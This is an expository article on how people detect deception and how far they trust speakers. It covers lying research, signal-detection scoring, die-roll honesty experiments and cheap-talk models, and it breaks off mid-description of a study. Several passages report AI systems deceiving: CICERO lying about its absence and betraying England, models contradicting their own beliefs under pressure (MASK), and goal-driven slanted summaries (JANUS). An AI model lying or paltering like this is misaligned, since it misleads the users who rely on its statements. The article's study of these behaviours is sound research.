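# How people detect deception and decide how far to trust what AI systems say

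## What does a listener have to work out to judge whether a speaker is honest?

Deception detection is the study of how people tell honest speakers from dishonest ones, and is part of a larger body of research on how people decide whom to believe. Psychologists in the field typically show volunteers a mix of truthful and lying speakers and ask which is which. Economists tend to use games in which a sender, who knows something, sends a message to a receiver, who reads it and acts on it. More recently, researchers have put AI systems in the speaker's place, especially large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text to produce language and are used in chatbots.

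Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) point out in *Epistemic Vigilance* that because people depend heavily on what others tell them, they risk being misinformed, either by accident or on purpose. The difference matters because better information would help an honest adviser who is wrong, but not a liar who already has it.

### Lies, errors and misleading truths

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) lists four conditions in the traditional definition: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. If Sophie knows she has homework but tells Nicole that she didn't get any today, she is lying, even if Nicole doesn't believe her.

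CICERO, a program that Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, provides a machine example. Players of this board game negotiate, form alliances and betray one another. After CICERO's servers went down for ten minutes, a human player asked where it had been, and the program replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) call this a bald-faced lie in *AI Deception*. The reply was false, and it may have helped CICERO pass for human. It is much less clear whether anything inside the program amounted to a belief about the outage, which the traditional definition of lying requires.

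An error is a false assertion made without any aim to mislead. For example, George makes an error if he tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction and wrongly believes it. A chatbot makes an error when it repeats a misconception from human writing, such as telling a user that cracking your knuckles a lot may cause arthritis. Engineers call many chatbot errors of this sort hallucinations, and *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) warns that people often confuse them with lies.

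A speaker can also mislead by telling the truth, which philosophers call paltering. John asks Mary, his girlfriend, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a chatbot example in which an assistant tells a customer that a fund has historically shown strong returns but leaves out the high risks.

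Deception is a broader category than lying. Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* defines it roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. A palter can do that, and so can a wordless act, such as wearing a wedding ring when unmarried. In an AI example, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend those waters. The promise was part of a plan to leave England exposed. On Carson's definition, deception has to succeed, whereas a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. To count lies, an experimenter therefore has to find out what the speaker believed, while counting deceptions requires finding out what the listener came to believe.

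Misleading truths are hard to measure because no sentence in them is false. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) used 160 invented scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against, and asked a model for a short summary to help a particular person decide. One version of the prompt was neutral, and the other gave the model an institutional role and a goal, such as increasing enrolment. Across 12 model set-ups, the goal hardly changed which facts appeared. The balance between favourable and adverse coverage moved by at most 0.03, whereas dropping one adverse fact from a summary would move that summary's balance by 0.33. The goal did change order and wording. Favourable facts came earlier, and the average phrasing score rose by 0.15 to 0.30 on a scale from −1 (phrasing that works against the goal) to +1 (phrasing that serves it). A fact-checker would have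 passed most of these summaries. Because the study scored only the texts and did not measure readers' beliefs, it shows a slant that could deceive but not how often it would.

### Whether the source knows, and whether it says what it thinks

A listener therefore has to judge both whether a source knows what it is talking about, usually called competence, and whether it says what it thinks, usually called honesty. A source can have either quality without the other.

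| | Says what it thinks | Does not say what it thinks |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows** | True statement. Believe it. | False statement, like Sophie's. Disbelieve it, and if there are only two options, pick the other. |
| **Does not know** | Error, like George's. Ask someone better informed. | A lie that may be true by luck. Ignore it. |

In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a speaker is both ignorant and dishonest. A prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, wants to mislead his interrogators about where a comrade is hiding. He believes the comrade is with his cousins, so he sends the interrogators to the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, so Ibbieta's statement is true even though he lied.

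The table leaves out the speaker's intentions, which matter in Mary's case. She knows the facts and believes each sentence she says, so a listener who checks her sentences one by one will judge her reliable. To detect her deception, John has to ask what she wants him to conclude.

Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, built a mathematical model of how children learn words from adults on nearly the same two qualities. In the model an informant is either knowledgeable or not (k) and either helpful or not (h). The child hears a label, ℓ, and has to work out the object's correct label, s, together with the character of the informant:

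P(s, k, h | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | s, k, h) × P(s) × P(k) × P(h)

The listener starts with how likely each combination of knowledge and helpfulness seemed beforehand, then weights it by how well it would explain what the informant just said. A simplified calculation shows why it is hard to judge knowledge and helpfulness separately. Suppose there are four possible answers and the listener knows the right one. Informed helpers always give it, informed deceivers never do, and uninformed speakers guess it a quarter of the time. Suppose also that the listener begins with a probability of 0.6 that the speaker is informed and 0.6 that the speaker is helpful, the mild optimism that best fitted the children's behaviour. After one wrong answer, the chance that the speaker is an informed deceiver is 44%, against 56% for an uninformed speaker. After five wrong answers in a row, the chance of an informed deceiver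 rises to 72%, because an uninformed speaker should have guessed right now and then.

Young children consider both qualities. In one experiment that Shafto and colleagues model, an informant looked under two cups, one of which hid a sweet, then pointed to one. Four-year-olds who had heard the informant was "a big liar" tended to choose the other cup.

Sperber and colleagues think that, among people, dishonesty is a bigger worry than error. Other people are on average mistaken no more often than we are, but their interests differ from ours. The point about error doesn't carry over to a chatbot, which may know far more than its user about one subject and fail at another that the user finds easy.

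### Honesty, truthfulness and the trouble with machine beliefs

Everyday speech treats "honest" and "truthful" as near synonyms. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, pull them apart. A system is honest if it states only what it believes, truthful if it states only what is true, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. An honest and undeluded system is truthful. An honest but deluded one is George. (A system that never states anything passes every test of its statements, so neither honesty nor truthfulness is worth much without some measure of how often the system answers.)

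Evans and colleagues prefer to enforce a standard of truthfulness on AI rather than one of honesty, because checking honesty requires access to the system's beliefs, while checking truthfulness requires only the statement and the world. An honesty standard also has a loophole. If training rewards a system both for stating a convenient falsehood and for being honest, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood.

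Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure honesty and accuracy separately. They asked each model about a fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as its belief. They scored accuracy by comparing this belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing it with what the model wrote when a prompt gave it a reason to state something false. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The experimenters built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not test for it, so strictly they observed only that models contradicted their own neutral answers.

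A speaker may also not care whether what they say is true. Liang and colleagues call this bullshit, a term they borrow from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, and measure it by correlating the probability a model internally assigns to a statement with whether it asserts the statement. A correlation near +1 indicates sincerity, and one near −1 indicates systematic lying. A correlation near zero indicates bullshit, because the model's assertions have almost no relation to its beliefs.

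All these measures presuppose that a model has something like beliefs, and philosophers dispute that. Lying as traditionally understood takes beliefs, intentions and the capacity to make assertions, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call it "highly controversial" whether even the most advanced models have any of them. (What ordinary people say about lying machines is a separate matter.)

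One way to avoid judging intention is to define deception by its results. Park and colleagues define it as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also leaves out intention and defines deception as signalling that induces false beliefs and so changes the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. Researchers can apply these definitions without settling what goes on inside a model, but the definitions change which cases count as deception. Park and colleagues discuss the knuckle-cracking answer as a case of deception because the model learned to imitate text rather than to be right, while anyone who requires an intention to mislead will call it an error.

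Others keep intention as a requirement for deception but define it by behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a test by Ward and co-authors. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have suited it just as well had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. By this test, Sophie intended Nicole to think there was no homework, because she could have kept quiet if Nicole had been certain to think so anyway. The test excludes accidental misleading and doesn't require a view about consciousness.

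There is now some direct evidence about whether AI models hold beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three domains, including screening patients for kidney disease, and asked 16 different questions about every case. Some asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The researchers then tested whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest. For highly capable models, it ranked the held-back answers correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time; for weaker models it did much less well. Capable models thus answer, at least in these settings, as if they held a fairly stable belief about each case. This does not show that they believe anything in the human sense, and the experiment did not test intention. Judging a model's honesty is also difficult in practice. *Difficulties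 with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a change of context easily alters a model's beliefs, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A false statement made as part of a role is not a lie.

### Scoring the judge

Suppose a judge hears 100 statements, 50 of them lies, and labels each one "lie" or "truth". Calling a lie a lie is a hit. Calling a truth a lie is a false alarm. Here are two invented judges:

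| | Trusting judge | Suspicious judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 20 of 50 lies (40%) | 40 of 50 lies (80%) |
| False alarms | 10 of 50 truths (20%) | 30 of 50 truths (60%) |
| Statements called true | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Correct verdicts | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Response bias (c) | +0.55 | −0.55 |

Two judges can both be right 60% of the time but differ in how readily they call a statement a lie, so researchers measure sensitivity and response bias separately. Sensitivity is the ability to tell lies from truths. Its standard measure is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where the hit rate is the share of lies judged to be lies, the false-alarm rate is the share of truths judged to be lies, and z converts each proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve. A judge who guesses scores zero. Response bias is the tendency to favor one verdict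 regardless of the evidence, measured by c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. A positive c means the judge leans towards "true", which psychologists call truth bias when people are judging messages.

The separation matters because plain accuracy depends on the share of statements that are lies. If the same two judges hear 100 statements of which only 10 are lies, the trusting judge gets 76 right and the suspicious one 44. With 90 lies the scores swap, though neither judge has become better or worse at telling lies from truths. A bare accuracy figure, such as the 54% that psychologists usually quote for people judging other people, is therefore hard to interpret without the share of lies in the material. Similarly, if a warning or training course makes people catch more lies but false alarms rise in step, it has only made them more suspicious.

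### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to take a source's word, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is behaviour, the extent to which a person's decision follows the source's advice. The two can differ, as when someone says in a survey that chatbots are untrustworthy and then pastes a chatbot's answer into an email. For numerical estimates, researchers often measure reliance as how far a person moves towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between their first guess and the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has a reliance of 0.5.

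Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a source and how often the source is right. For example, a user who would get 75 of 100 questions right alone over-relies on a chatbot that gets 60 right if they adopt its answers on 80 questions chosen at random. They can expect 63 correct answers (48 from the chatbot and 15 of their own), 12 fewer than without help. Another user would get 60 right alone and has a chatbot that gets 90 right, but under-relies on it by following it on only 20 questions, also chosen at random. This user can expect 66 correct answers, 24 fewer than if they had always followed the chatbot, so under-reliance loses more correct answers in these examples.

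Users also have to tell which answers are wrong, because matching their trust to a chatbot's overall accuracy is still not enough. Consider a user who follows a 60%-accurate chatbot on 60 questions out of 100, chosen blindly. The user looks perfectly calibrated but, on average, accepts 24 wrong answers and rejects 24 right ones.

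## How often do people lie when nobody can check, and do they lie more to machines?

Whether a trusting listener does better than a suspicious one depends on the base rate of lies, the share of messages in a setting that are lies. Measuring it is hard, because whoever counts the lies has to know the truth. In *Lies in disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) got around this by asking people to roll a die in private and report the result. They could not see what any one person rolled, but they knew what a large group of honest people would report. They also cite a 1996 survey in which people said they lied in 20 to 31% of their social interactions, but surveys have no such benchmark, so there is no way to tell how honest those answers were.

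### The private die roll

Between 2004 and 2007, the two economists added a task lasting under ten minutes to the end of other experiments at a Zurich laboratory. They gave each student a six-sided die and offered extra money for filling in a questionnaire. A first roll of 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs, and a 6 earned nothing. Each student rolled in private, memorised the first number, rolled again as often as they liked, and then typed the first number into a computer. The experimenters stayed out of the room.

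The stated purpose of the extra rolls was to check that the die was fair. They also meant that the number left showing on the die did not have to match the one reported, and they gave students who wanted to lie an excuse, since they could report a number from a later roll instead of the first.

If everyone reports a die roll honestly, each number makes up about a sixth (16.7%) of the reports. In Zurich, 35% of students claimed a 5 and 27% claimed a 4, so some of them must have been lying, but nobody can tell which ones. About a sixth of the students would have rolled a 5, so nearly half of those who claimed a 5 were probably telling the truth.

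The distribution also gives a rough estimate of how many people were honest. Nobody gains by falsely reporting a 6, so anyone who reports one is presumably honest. Only about one honest person in six rolls a 6, so the share of honest people is about six times the share of 6s. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that 39% of students were honest, which implies that about 6.5% of reports were 6s. They also estimate that about 20% lied for the full 5 francs and roughly another 20% clearly lied but claimed less than the maximum, which is called partial lying. These estimates leave about a fifth of the students unclassified.

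Changing the conditions made little difference. Students lied somewhat less when the money came out of another student's share, and somewhat more when they took coins from an envelope and dropped the rest into a box, so that the experimenters could not see even what each person claimed. Partial lying occurred in every version.

Other researchers have found ways to identify individual lies. According to Discover's *The Many Kinds of Dishonesty*, David Pascual-Ezama and colleagues sent 172 volunteers to a website with a virtual die and secretly logged the rolls. Of the volunteers, 60% were not fully honest, close to the 61% in the Zurich study.

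### How much of the possible gain people take

In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies in which people privately rolled a die, flipped a coin or did a similar task, and were paid according to the result they reported. The studies had more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. To compare different tasks, the researchers put each group's average report on a scale from 0, the average expected if everyone was honest, to 1, the average if everyone claimed the highest payoff. The overall average was 0.234, which means that people took, on average, a little under a quarter of what they could have gained by lying.

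Take a die that pays its face value in dollars, so that a 6 pays the most. Honest reports average (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) / 6 = 3.5. If everyone claimed a 6, the average would be 6, so the most a group can gain by lying is 2.5 per person. The observed average is then

3.5 + 0.234 × 2.5 ≈ 4.1

We can't tell from this figure how many people lied. The average would be 4.1 if 23% of people always claimed a 6 and everyone else was honest, or if 70% of people added one point to every roll below 6. The reports suggest a mixture of the two. In almost all the die-roll experiments, Abeler and colleagues found more reports of the second-highest number than chance would produce, which is a sign of partial lying. In experiments with repeated coin flips, fewer than one person in 20 claimed the winning side every time.

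People did not lie more when they could gain more money, even though the largest possible gain ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars. No country's average was much above 0.5. Men reported slightly higher numbers than women, by 0.06 on the same scale. Average reports also stayed level when people made as many as 60 in a row. In the Zurich experiment, by contrast, students who happened to take part a second time were less honest than before. The pooled result rests on far more data, but it concerns repeated reports within an experiment, not people returning to an experiment they already know.

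Most laboratory participants are students, and other people may behave differently. Abeler, Becker and Falk phoned a representative sample of Germans at home and gave them a strong incentive to misreport with no risk of being found out. Taken together, the reports were close to what honest people would have given. The study doesn't show whether the people, the home setting or the telephone made the difference.

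### Being honest and being seen as honest

For decades economists assumed that people misreport private information whenever it pays. Abeler and colleagues tested a wide range of explanations for why so many don't, and concluded that two motives matter most: people want to be honest, and they want others to see them as honest. A simple utility function, which gives the value to a person of each possible report, contains both:

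U(r) = r − c × 1[r ≠ w] − k × L(r)

Here w is the number the person rolled and r is the number they report, which is also their payoff. The term 1[r ≠ w] equals 1 if they lie and 0 if they don't, so c measures how much they mind lying itself. L(r) is the share of liars among everyone who reports r, and k measures how much the person minds being taken for a liar.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of the people who report a 6 are liars, as are a fifth of those who report a 5 and none of those who report a lower number. Three people each roll a 2:

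| | Value of reporting 2 | Value of reporting 5 | Value of reporting 6 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minds lying a little, doesn't care how it looks (c = 1, k = 0) | 2 | 4 | 5 | Full lie |
| Minds lying a little, cares how it looks (c = 1, k = 4) | 2 | 3.2 | 3 | Partial lie |
| Minds lying a lot, cares how it looks (c = 5, k = 4) | 2 | −0.8 | −1 | Truth |

The person in the middle row reports a 5 instead of a 6 because so many other liars report a 6 that it looks suspicious. If those liars switched to 5, a 5 would look suspicious too, so each person's best report depends on what everyone else reports.

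Some theoretical models include only one of the two motives. *Lies in Disguise* (2016), a theoretical paper with the same main title as the Zurich study, assumes that people dislike being thought to have cheated, in proportion to how much others think they cheated. Its model can produce a mix of full liars, partial liars and honest people. Other models include only a dislike of lying itself.

Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments to tell such models apart. In one, they varied how likely a high-paying outcome was. People who mind only the act of lying should lie equally often whatever the likelihood, but people who also mind being suspected of lying should lie more when the high outcome is common, because claiming it then raises less suspicion. Participants did lie more when it was common. In another comparison, participants lied less when the experimenters could see the true outcome,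 as one would expect if they cared what the experimenters thought of them.

These results show that people care about looking honest, but that this concern alone doesn't explain what they report. If c is zero, the true roll, w, drops out of the formula, and a person who rolled a 6 faces the same choice as a person who rolled a 2. Some people with high rolls should then report lower numbers to look honest. Hardly anyone did so in these experiments, which suggests that the true number matters to people even when nobody else can see it.

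### Can different lying tasks be averaged?

In 2019, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig published a second large meta-analysis, covering a wider set of tasks. Besides coin flips and die rolls, it included matrix tasks, in which people report how many puzzles they solved, and sender-receiver games, in which one player can mislead another for money. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, it covered 565 experiments with 44,050 participants, and 42% of men and 38% of women lied. The estimated chance of lying fell from about 47% at age 20 to about 35% at age 60.

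On average, 52% of people lied in die-roll tasks but only 30% in coin-flip tasks. Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) argue in *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on the blog Data Colada, that we can learn little from this comparison because the studies differ in much more than the task.

The meta-analysis's averages include one study recorded as 100% lying. In that study, students at a German university flipped a coin four times and earned a euro for every tails they reported. Only about 4 of the 60 students in the laboratory group should have thrown no tails, but nobody reported zero. The meta-analysis estimated lying from reports of the lowest outcome, so it counted everyone as a liar because about four expected reports were missing.

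In another study, participants could roll a die in front of the experimenter for a possible 2 euros or in private for a possible 1 euro. Choosing the private roll makes sense mainly for someone who plans to cheat, and 47% chose it. The meta-analysis included only this group and recorded a lying rate of 100%.

Other studies lowered the averages. Twelve Franciscan nuns rolled a die for money and showed no sign of lying for gain. In another paper, people in 16 countries flipped a coin and got a Lindt chocolate if they reported the winning side. Each country had three conditions, so the paper appears in the meta-analysis 48 times. About 18% of its participants lied, perhaps because the others didn't much want the chocolate. Counting that paper once would raise the average for coin flips from 30% to 35%.

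In their reply, the meta-analysts accepted two of the criticisms: they had miscoded two experimental conditions, and they should have left out the study in which people chose their own game. After correcting these problems and excluding experiments with too few expected low outcomes, they still found 50% lying with dice and 30% with coins. The gap in past studies therefore seems real, but the meta-analysts agree that only controlled experiments can show whether the dice cause it.

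The objection also means that the overall lying rate of roughly 40% cannot serve as a general base rate of lies. It depends on the tasks, rewards and participants that researchers chose, and it could be far too high or too low for a job interview or an online sale. The average of 0.234 that Abeler and colleagues found uses every report, not only the lowest ones, but it depends on the same choices and so cannot serve as a general base rate either.

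### Reporting to a machine

Researchers can test whether people lie more to machines by giving comparable groups the same task and changing only who receives the report. *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal, 2022) describes two experiments in which 848 participants in total could cheat for money without being detected. Participants cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine as when they dealt with a person. Giving the machine human features did not change how much they cheated.

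People were especially reluctant to report unlikely outcomes, such as a long run of winning coin flips, to another person, which suggests that concern about looking dishonest explains the difference. In the utility function above, an unlikely report has a high L(r) because few people could have obtained that outcome honestly. Someone who cares less about a machine's opinion has a lower k when reporting to one, and so has less reason to avoid suspicious claims.

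In the second experiment, participants could choose to deal with a person or a machine, and dishonest people tended to choose the machine. An organisation that offers both channels may therefore see more lying through the automated one, both because dealing with a machine leads some people to lie more and because people who already intend to lie are more likely to choose it.

People were also more honest with a human than with a chatbot in a 2024 experiment by Biener and Waeber, described in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025). Participants reported the results of private random draws that determined their pay.

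In both cases, nobody could catch the liars. Protte and Mir Djawadi tested what happens when a machine can check. In their experiment at Paderborn University, 170 students each drew a card from an urn and reported its number. The students knew the cards ran from 1 to 6, but not that 95 of the 100 cards showed a 2, so the experimenters could treat almost any higher report as a lie. One student per session won 15 euros times the number they reported, subject to an audit.

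In the audit, a higher report was more likely to trigger a check of the card, and a larger exaggeration was more likely to lead to a penalty once the card was checked. A student who drew a 2 and reported a 6 had a 6 in 10 chance of being checked and, if checked, a 4 in 6 chance of a penalty, which makes 40% overall. If that student won the draw, their expected payoff was 0.6 × €90 + 0.4 × €15 = €60, compared with €30 for telling the truth. Reporting a 6 was the best choice for anyone who cared only about the average payoff.

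A person or a computer program carried out the audit, using the same rules and odds. Half the groups knew the rules, and the others knew only that a person or a machine would decide.

| | Person, rules known | Machine, rules known | Person, rules hidden | Machine, rules hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 48 | 41 | 43 | 38 |
| Honest | 52.1% | 51.2% | 60.5% | 42.1% |
| Partial lie | 35.4% | 39.0% | 18.6% | 10.5% |
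| Full lie (reported a 6) | 12.5% | 9.7% | 20.9% | 47.4% |
| Average exaggeration among liars | 2.26 | 2.40 | 3.06 | 3.73 |

Students who knew the rules behaved almost the same towards the person and the machine. Among students who didn't know the rules, those who lied to the machine told bigger lies than those who lied to the person, and nearly half of everyone who reported to the machine claimed a 6. The share of students who lied at all did not differ reliably between the four groups.

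Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that when people know the odds, they treat the report as a calculated gamble, and it matters little who runs the audit. When the rules are hidden, people cannot make that calculation, and they may find it easier to excuse lying to a machine than to a person. The students did not seem to think the machine was easier to fool, since most considered human auditors more error-prone.

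The comparison between the person and the machine under hidden rules is fragile because it rests on 17 liars in one group and 22 in the other, and the difference in the size of their lies is barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). The effect of hiding the machine's rules is much clearer (p < 0.0001). A human still checked the card in the machine groups, which may have made those students more careful. The instructions also called the machine an algorithm, so students might have treated a conversational AI system differently.

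Some machines do seem to discourage lying. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite experiments in which people cheated less in the presence of a robot or digital avatar than when they were alone, as long as it showed signs of being aware of the situation. This was true even when it had no power to intervene. These results are compatible with those of Cohn and colleagues, who compared a machine with a person, because a machine may discourage lying less than a person does but more than being alone does.

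## When should a listener believe a speaker who has something to gain?

A listener who can't check a claim often knows what the speaker wants. A regional manager who asks head office for money probably wants a bit more than the project needs, and a car dealer wants to sell the car whatever its condition. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it takes no money or effort and nobody can check it. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which a sender gives a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. The model assumes that both players are selfish, reason perfectly and know each other's interests, so it leaves out the dislike of lying that keeps many people honest about a die roll. Even under these assumptions, the receiver should sometimes believe the sender if the claim is vague enough.

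### Why a vague claim can be more credible than an exact one

In the textbook case, the fact, θ, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The receiver chooses an action, a, and wants it to match θ. The sender wants the action to be higher than θ by a fixed amount, b, which is the sender's bias:

Receiver's loss = (a − θ)²

Sender's loss = (a − θ − b)²

Suppose a manager wants $50,000 more than a project needs. If head office grants whatever the manager asks for, a manager whose project needs $300,000 will ask for $350,000. If head office learns to subtract $50,000 from every request, the manager will ask for $400,000. Head office can't trust exact figures, because the manager always gains by exaggerating a little.

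Now suppose the manager says only that the project is small, medium or large, and head office grants the average for that category. The manager can then exaggerate only by naming a larger category. If medium projects get 0.30 and large ones get 0.73, a manager who wants 0.35 does better by honestly saying "medium".

This works only if the boundaries between categories are in the right places. A manager exactly on a boundary must find the two neighbouring grants equally good, so the budget that manager wants must lie halfway between them. For three boundaries in a row, t₀, t₁ and t₂, with each grant at the midpoint of its category, this means

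t₁ + b = ½ [(t₀ + t₁)/2 + (t₁ + t₂)/2]

which simplifies to

t₂ − t₁ = (t₁ − t₀) + 4b

Each category is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has width x, then N categories fill the range from 0 to 1 when Nx + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. Since x must be positive, N categories are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.05, the left side of this condition is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. Their widths are about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, which puts the boundaries at 0.13 and 0.47. A larger bias allows fewer categories:

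| Bias (b) | Most categories possible | Boundaries | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 37% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 100% |

The last column compares the receiver's average squared error with what it would be without any message. It uses a formula for this error from *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides (Jiang, 2025): 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two categories are impossible and the receiver should ignore the sender.

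The categories get wider towards the top because the sender wants to exaggerate. With b = 0.05, "small" narrows θ to a range of 0.13, while "large" leaves a range of 0.53. A listener therefore learns more from a claim that goes against the speaker's interest. Jiang describes a related result by Morgan and Stocken that if investors think a stock analyst might have a reason to promote a share, the analyst can still credibly report bad news, but not good news.

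The bias doesn't get the manager a bigger budget on average, because head office allows for it. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), slides from an MIT course, shows that the vagueness leaves both of them worse off. Before learning the project's cost, the manager would want to make a binding promise to report it truthfully and exactly, if that were possible.

The model also has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player gains by changing alone, in which the sender babbles and the receiver pays no attention. If head office ignores every request, the manager has no reason to make requests informative, and head office then has no reason to read them. Crawford and Sobel argued informally that players would settle on the most informative equilibrium instead. (Their original proof that such equilibria exist contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected without changing the theorem.)

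Some conflicts of interest rule out belief completely. A dealer with one car, who wants to sell it whatever its condition, can say nothing credible about it, but a dealer with two cars who doesn't mind which one sells can credibly say which is better. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, the value to the buyer of each of two items, and of buying nothing, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without advice, the buyer buys half the time. If the seller says which item is better, the chance of a sale rises to two-thirds, and both buyer and seller gain. Wolitzky doubts that this result is robust, since even a slight private preference for selling one item could decide which one the seller recommends.

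### Proof and silence

A dealer with an inspection certificate can offer proof instead of cheap talk. In the theory of verifiable disclosure, a speaker can hide information but cannot lie about it, so the listener should treat silence as bad news. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) traces the theory to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981.

Suppose inspectors grade cars from 1 to 5, all grades are equally common, and each dealer has a certificate of the car's grade that costs nothing to show. Dealers with a 5 show it. Buyers then expect an average of 2.5 from a silent dealer, so dealers with a 3 or a 4 do better by showing their certificates too. That leaves only 1s and 2s, which average 1.5, so dealers with a 2 also show theirs. In the end, only dealers with a 1 stay silent. Economists call this process unravelling. It depends on buyers knowing that the dealer has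 a certificate, because a dealer whose car was never inspected has nothing to show.

Real receivers may not be suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin ran a disclosure game in the laboratory and found that receivers inferred too little from silence. In the car example, suppose buyers always assume, as in the first step, that a silent dealer has an average car, a 2.5. Dealers with a 1 or a 2 will then keep quiet, and buyers will overrate their cars by a full grade on average.

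Many real claims fall between cheap talk and proof, because lying is possible but has a downside for the liar. In Kartik's model of such claims, senders exaggerate, but what they say is still informative.

### People tell more truth and believe more than the theory predicts

Cai and Wang (2006) tested the cheap-talk model in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*. They used a simplified game with few possible states, messages and actions, and varied how far the players' interests diverged. As the theory predicts, senders revealed less when their interests were further from the receivers'. But their messages were still more informative than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on them more than it predicts. Despite this extra trust, receivers' average payoffs were close to the prediction.

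*Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) reports similar overcommunication in Taiwan. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) summarises 25 years of experiments and reports that less information gets through as interests diverge, but that there is little or no evidence that people use the categories in the model. Instead, senders tend to name an exact figure and exaggerate it.

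One explanation is that people dislike lying. *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (Gneezy, 2005), a standard reference on this, uses a game in which the experimenter knows the truth and can count lies directly, which isn't possible with a private die roll. Senders lied less when a lie would cost the receiver more.

Another explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. Suppose the simplest senders tell the truth and the simplest receivers believe them. A cleverer sender adds 0.05 to exploit a believer, a cleverer receiver subtracts 0.05, a still cleverer sender adds 0.10, and so on. If players stop after a step or two, a receiver can still learn a lot about the truth from the sender's figure, particularly if the receiver guesses how far the sender has gone. Vague categories become necessary only if the reasoning never stops. These explanations are compatible, and each predicts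 exaggerated but informative messages.

The extra honesty may not last. When Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, had two senders compete to influence a receiver, the senders exaggerated more over time and communication began to break down. Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal, in *What makes communication informative?*, report a similar pattern in experiments on campaign promises, where inexperienced candidates start out truthful and voters typically believe them, but candidates soon learn to lie.

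Anbarci and colleagues also tested a case in which the theory predicts that the receiver should not believe either sender. Two senders each knew their own quality and their rival's, and each wanted the receiver to pick them, much as two electricians might compete for a job. Receivers earned more by picking the better one. Depending on the version of the experiment, each sender could send a single number, write one free-form message, or chat privately with the receiver.

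Many senders told the truth, especially the better ones, while the worse ones typically overstated their own quality and understated their rival's. When senders communicated through numbers or single messages, receivers chose no better than chance. In the chat version, they chose correctly almost two-thirds of the time. Receivers did well when both senders made precise claims that pointed to the same choice, and poorly when the claims were vague or conflicting. Chat made precise, consistent claims more likely because receivers could ask a vague sender for a number or confront one sender with what the other had said. Some honesty among senders is therefore not enough to help a receiver who can't find out which one is honest.

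### Promises written by ChatGPT

A promise is cheap talk about what the speaker will do. In *Trust in times of AI*, Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023) tested whether promises still work if an AI system may have written them. They recruited 1,082 people online for a game between a truster and a trustee. If the truster stays out, both get £1.25. If the truster goes in, the trustee can either keep £3.50 and leave the truster with nothing, or take £2.50 and roll a die, in which case the truster has a five-in-six chance of getting £3 and otherwise gets nothing. A truster who gets nothing can't tell whether the trustee kept the £3.50 or rolled the die and it came up badly.

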